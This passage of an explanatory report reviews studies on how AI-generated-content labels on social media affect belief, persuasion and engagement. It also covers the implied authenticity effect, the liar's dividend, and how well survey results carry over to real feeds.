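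Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels on political images changed people's views about whether a human had made them, but not about whether the content was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so, perhaps because some people regard AI as a neutral expert on science. This was one fairly small study, and most of the others found that an AI label lowers belief or leaves it unchanged.

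More detailed provenance information can cause confusion too. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with records of the media's origin and edits, similar to Content Credentials. The records made people trust deceptive media less, particularly when a record showed that a picture combined several others. But some participants disbelieved honest media when its record was incomplete or invalid. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that Feng's participants confused the credibility of the picture with that of its record. Honest people will often post files with broken records as long as many editing programs don't support the standard.

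### Persuasion and engagement

AI labels can make viewers doubt a post without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as drug imports and pay for college athletes, under different authorship labels. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages labeled as AI-generated were just as persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label on a policy news article lowered its perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy, but not their support for it.

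Both studies used text, so the results may not carry over to video. Who wrote an argument for importing drugs doesn't affect how good it is, but a video of a bursting dam matters only as evidence that a dam burst. Labels should therefore reduce the influence of fake footage of events more than that of AI-made opinion. The invented Talarico monologue in the Texas Senate race falls between these cases, because viewers may discount the speech but still be influenced by its caricature of him.

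The best field data on labels measure engagement, not belief. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring disclosure of AI content, and also ran online experiments. Science Says' summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, reports that the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and that disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%. It doesn't separate the TikTok result from the experimental results.

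Carney and colleagues argue that viewers feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made little effort. They rule out general dislike of AI and worries about quality as explanations. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer also found lower engagement when identical content carried an AI label. Engagement fell much less when the label described the content as only AI-enhanced.

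*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. But it compared different posts, and creators choose which ones to label, so differences between the posts could hide a real drop in engagement caused by the label. Carney and colleagues' data follow a change in policy, so they are stronger evidence about cause, though other things on TikTok may have changed at the same time.

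A label can reduce engagement without preventing deception, as when a labelled cartoon that deceived nobody gets fewer likes. Losing likes gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI, much as candidates in the political ad experiment had a reason to leave out the disclaimer. If a creator's $500 monthly income fell in proportion to likes, disclosure would cost about $35 to $40 a month.

### The implied authenticity effect

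People who see labels on some AI content may assume that unlabeled content is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, after a similar effect in fact-checking.

Suppose 100 AI fakes circulate, viewers believe each one half the time, and the platform labels 30. If the labels cut belief in those 30 from 50% to 40% and change nothing else, someone who sees all 100 will believe 47 on average instead of 50. But if the labels also make viewers trust unlabelled posts more, and belief in the other 70 fakes rises to 52%, the viewer will believe 48.4 (12 labelled and 36.4 unlabelled), which reduces the benefit by almost half. If belief in the unlabelled fakes rises to 55%, the total will be 50.5, which is worse than having no labels.

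In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting fact-check warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues put this effect at about a third the size of the warnings' direct effect. Later experiments have looked for the same pattern with AI labels.

| Study | What some posts carried | Effect on posts without it |
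|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues | Fact-check warnings on headlines | Perceived accuracy up about 1.1 points out of 100 |
| Altay and Gilardi | AI labels on headlines | No significant change |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI labels on images | More belief in false claims with human-made images; no clear change for true ones |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | AI labels in political news posts | Perceived authenticity up |
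| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on images | Up 1.9 points out of 100 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | AI labels on political images | Close to zero |

Altay and Gilardi detected no effect, but the margin of error in their second experiment reached about two points on a 100-point scale, so they could have missed an effect as small as the German one. Sanderson and colleagues explain their near-zero result as two effects that cancel out. Labels made later unlabelled fakes seem more authentic, but they also made people more suspicious in general. The effect probably exists for images and is small.

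When few fakes are labelled, even a small rise in belief in the unlabelled ones can outweigh the benefit of labelling. If a label lowers belief in a fake by L points and raises belief in each unlabelled fake by s points, labelling reduces total belief in AI fakes only when the labelled share exceeds s/(L + s). The German figures give a threshold of 1.9/(9.1 + 1.9), or about 17%. Pennycook's figures, which come from a different kind of label, give about 26%. Rijsbosch and colleagues measured 33% coverage, which is above both thresholds.

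However, this calculation leaves out fakes that aren't AI-generated and so never get an AI label. If the example also includes 100 old clips with false captions, which viewers also believe half the time, a two-point rise takes belief in all of them to 52%, because none is labelled. The viewer now believes 100.4 of the 200 false posts, against 100 without any labelling. The added belief in miscaptioned clips outweighs the gain on AI fakes, and such clips made up much of the false footage of the Iran war. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result for false claims with human-made images is evidence that such a rise in belief can happen.

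Greater trust in unlabelled posts is a benefit when the posts are genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief in unlabelled real photographs rose by 2.4 points, while the 1.1-point rise for unlabelled fakes was not statistically significant. They caution that their sample was too small to establish whether the two effects differ. If the effect is mainly on real photographs, labels would help people trust them, including the one from Tehran that an X account called AI-made.

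### The liar's dividend

Excessive doubt benefits people who dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this benefit, called the liar's dividend, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician among voters of both parties, and it worked better than silence or an apology.

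In a 2024 study, politicians' tactic of calling coverage fake worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The surveys predate today's video generators, which make it more plausible that a video is fake, so the video result may no longer hold.

Labels could shrink the dividend if platforms labelled nearly every AI-made video, because a missing label would then be strong evidence that a video is real. At present it is very weak evidence. Suppose that 5% of videos are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those. An unlabelled video then has a 3.4% chance of being AI-made, compared with 5% for any video. If the platform labelled 95% of them, the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

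Viewers may also doubt accurate labels. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, the group with correct labels saw no mistakes, but when asked, 67.3% of them reported an impression that some AI images had gone unlabelled, and 48.9% that human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have prompted some of these answers. Still, viewers like these would be receptive to a politician who said that the platform had missed a fake.

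A wrong label on a genuine video would be worse, since the politician could cite the platform's own label. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels made people see less human involvement in an image whether or not AI had produced it. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real videos were fake. But Altay and Gilardi found no loss of trust in news or journalists among people who had seen AI labels.

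No one appears to have tested whether AI labels elsewhere in a feed affect how readily viewers believe a false denial. Today's patchy labels probably leave the liar's dividend about the same or enlarge it slightly. Proof of authenticity should do more to shrink it. In Pennycook's experiments, adding "verified" tags to some true headlines removed the implied truth effect, because viewers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. A signed record from a camera could similarly help viewers recognize a genuine video of a politician, if they understand the record better than Feng's participants did.

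### From a survey to a feed

These experiments make labels easier to notice than they are on a phone. Höltervennhoff and colleagues instructed participants to look for false claims and told those in the labelled groups that the platform labelled AI images. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post, and some people still reported that they had missed the label at first. In a feed, where people give many posts only a few seconds, more people would miss it. If a label lowers belief by 10 points among people who notice it, and only 30% do, the average effect is 3 points. The implied authenticity effect should shrink as well, because people who have never noticed a label cannot draw conclusions from its absence.

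Exposure also lasted only minutes. In real use, people may see labels every day for years, and could learn either to ignore them or to understand them better. Wittenberg and colleagues note earlier research in which warnings became less effective with repetition. Their own data come from late 2023, when most people had little experience of generative AI, so the size of the original effect may also have changed since then.

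Most of the sharing data record only what people said they would do. The TikTok data record real behaviour, but cannot show whether anyone believed a fake. Samples recruited online also tend to be young and skilled with technology. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' study, older participants were more likely to believe the AI images, but only about 2% of participants were 55 or older.

The main belief experiments tested headlines and still images, while X's war rule covers only video. Movement and sound might make a fake convincing enough that viewers believe it despite a small label, or a label that stays on screen throughout a clip might be harder to miss. A platform could test this by randomly varying the size and wording of its video labels and asking a sample of viewers a few days later whether the event shown had happened. No platform appears to have published such a test.
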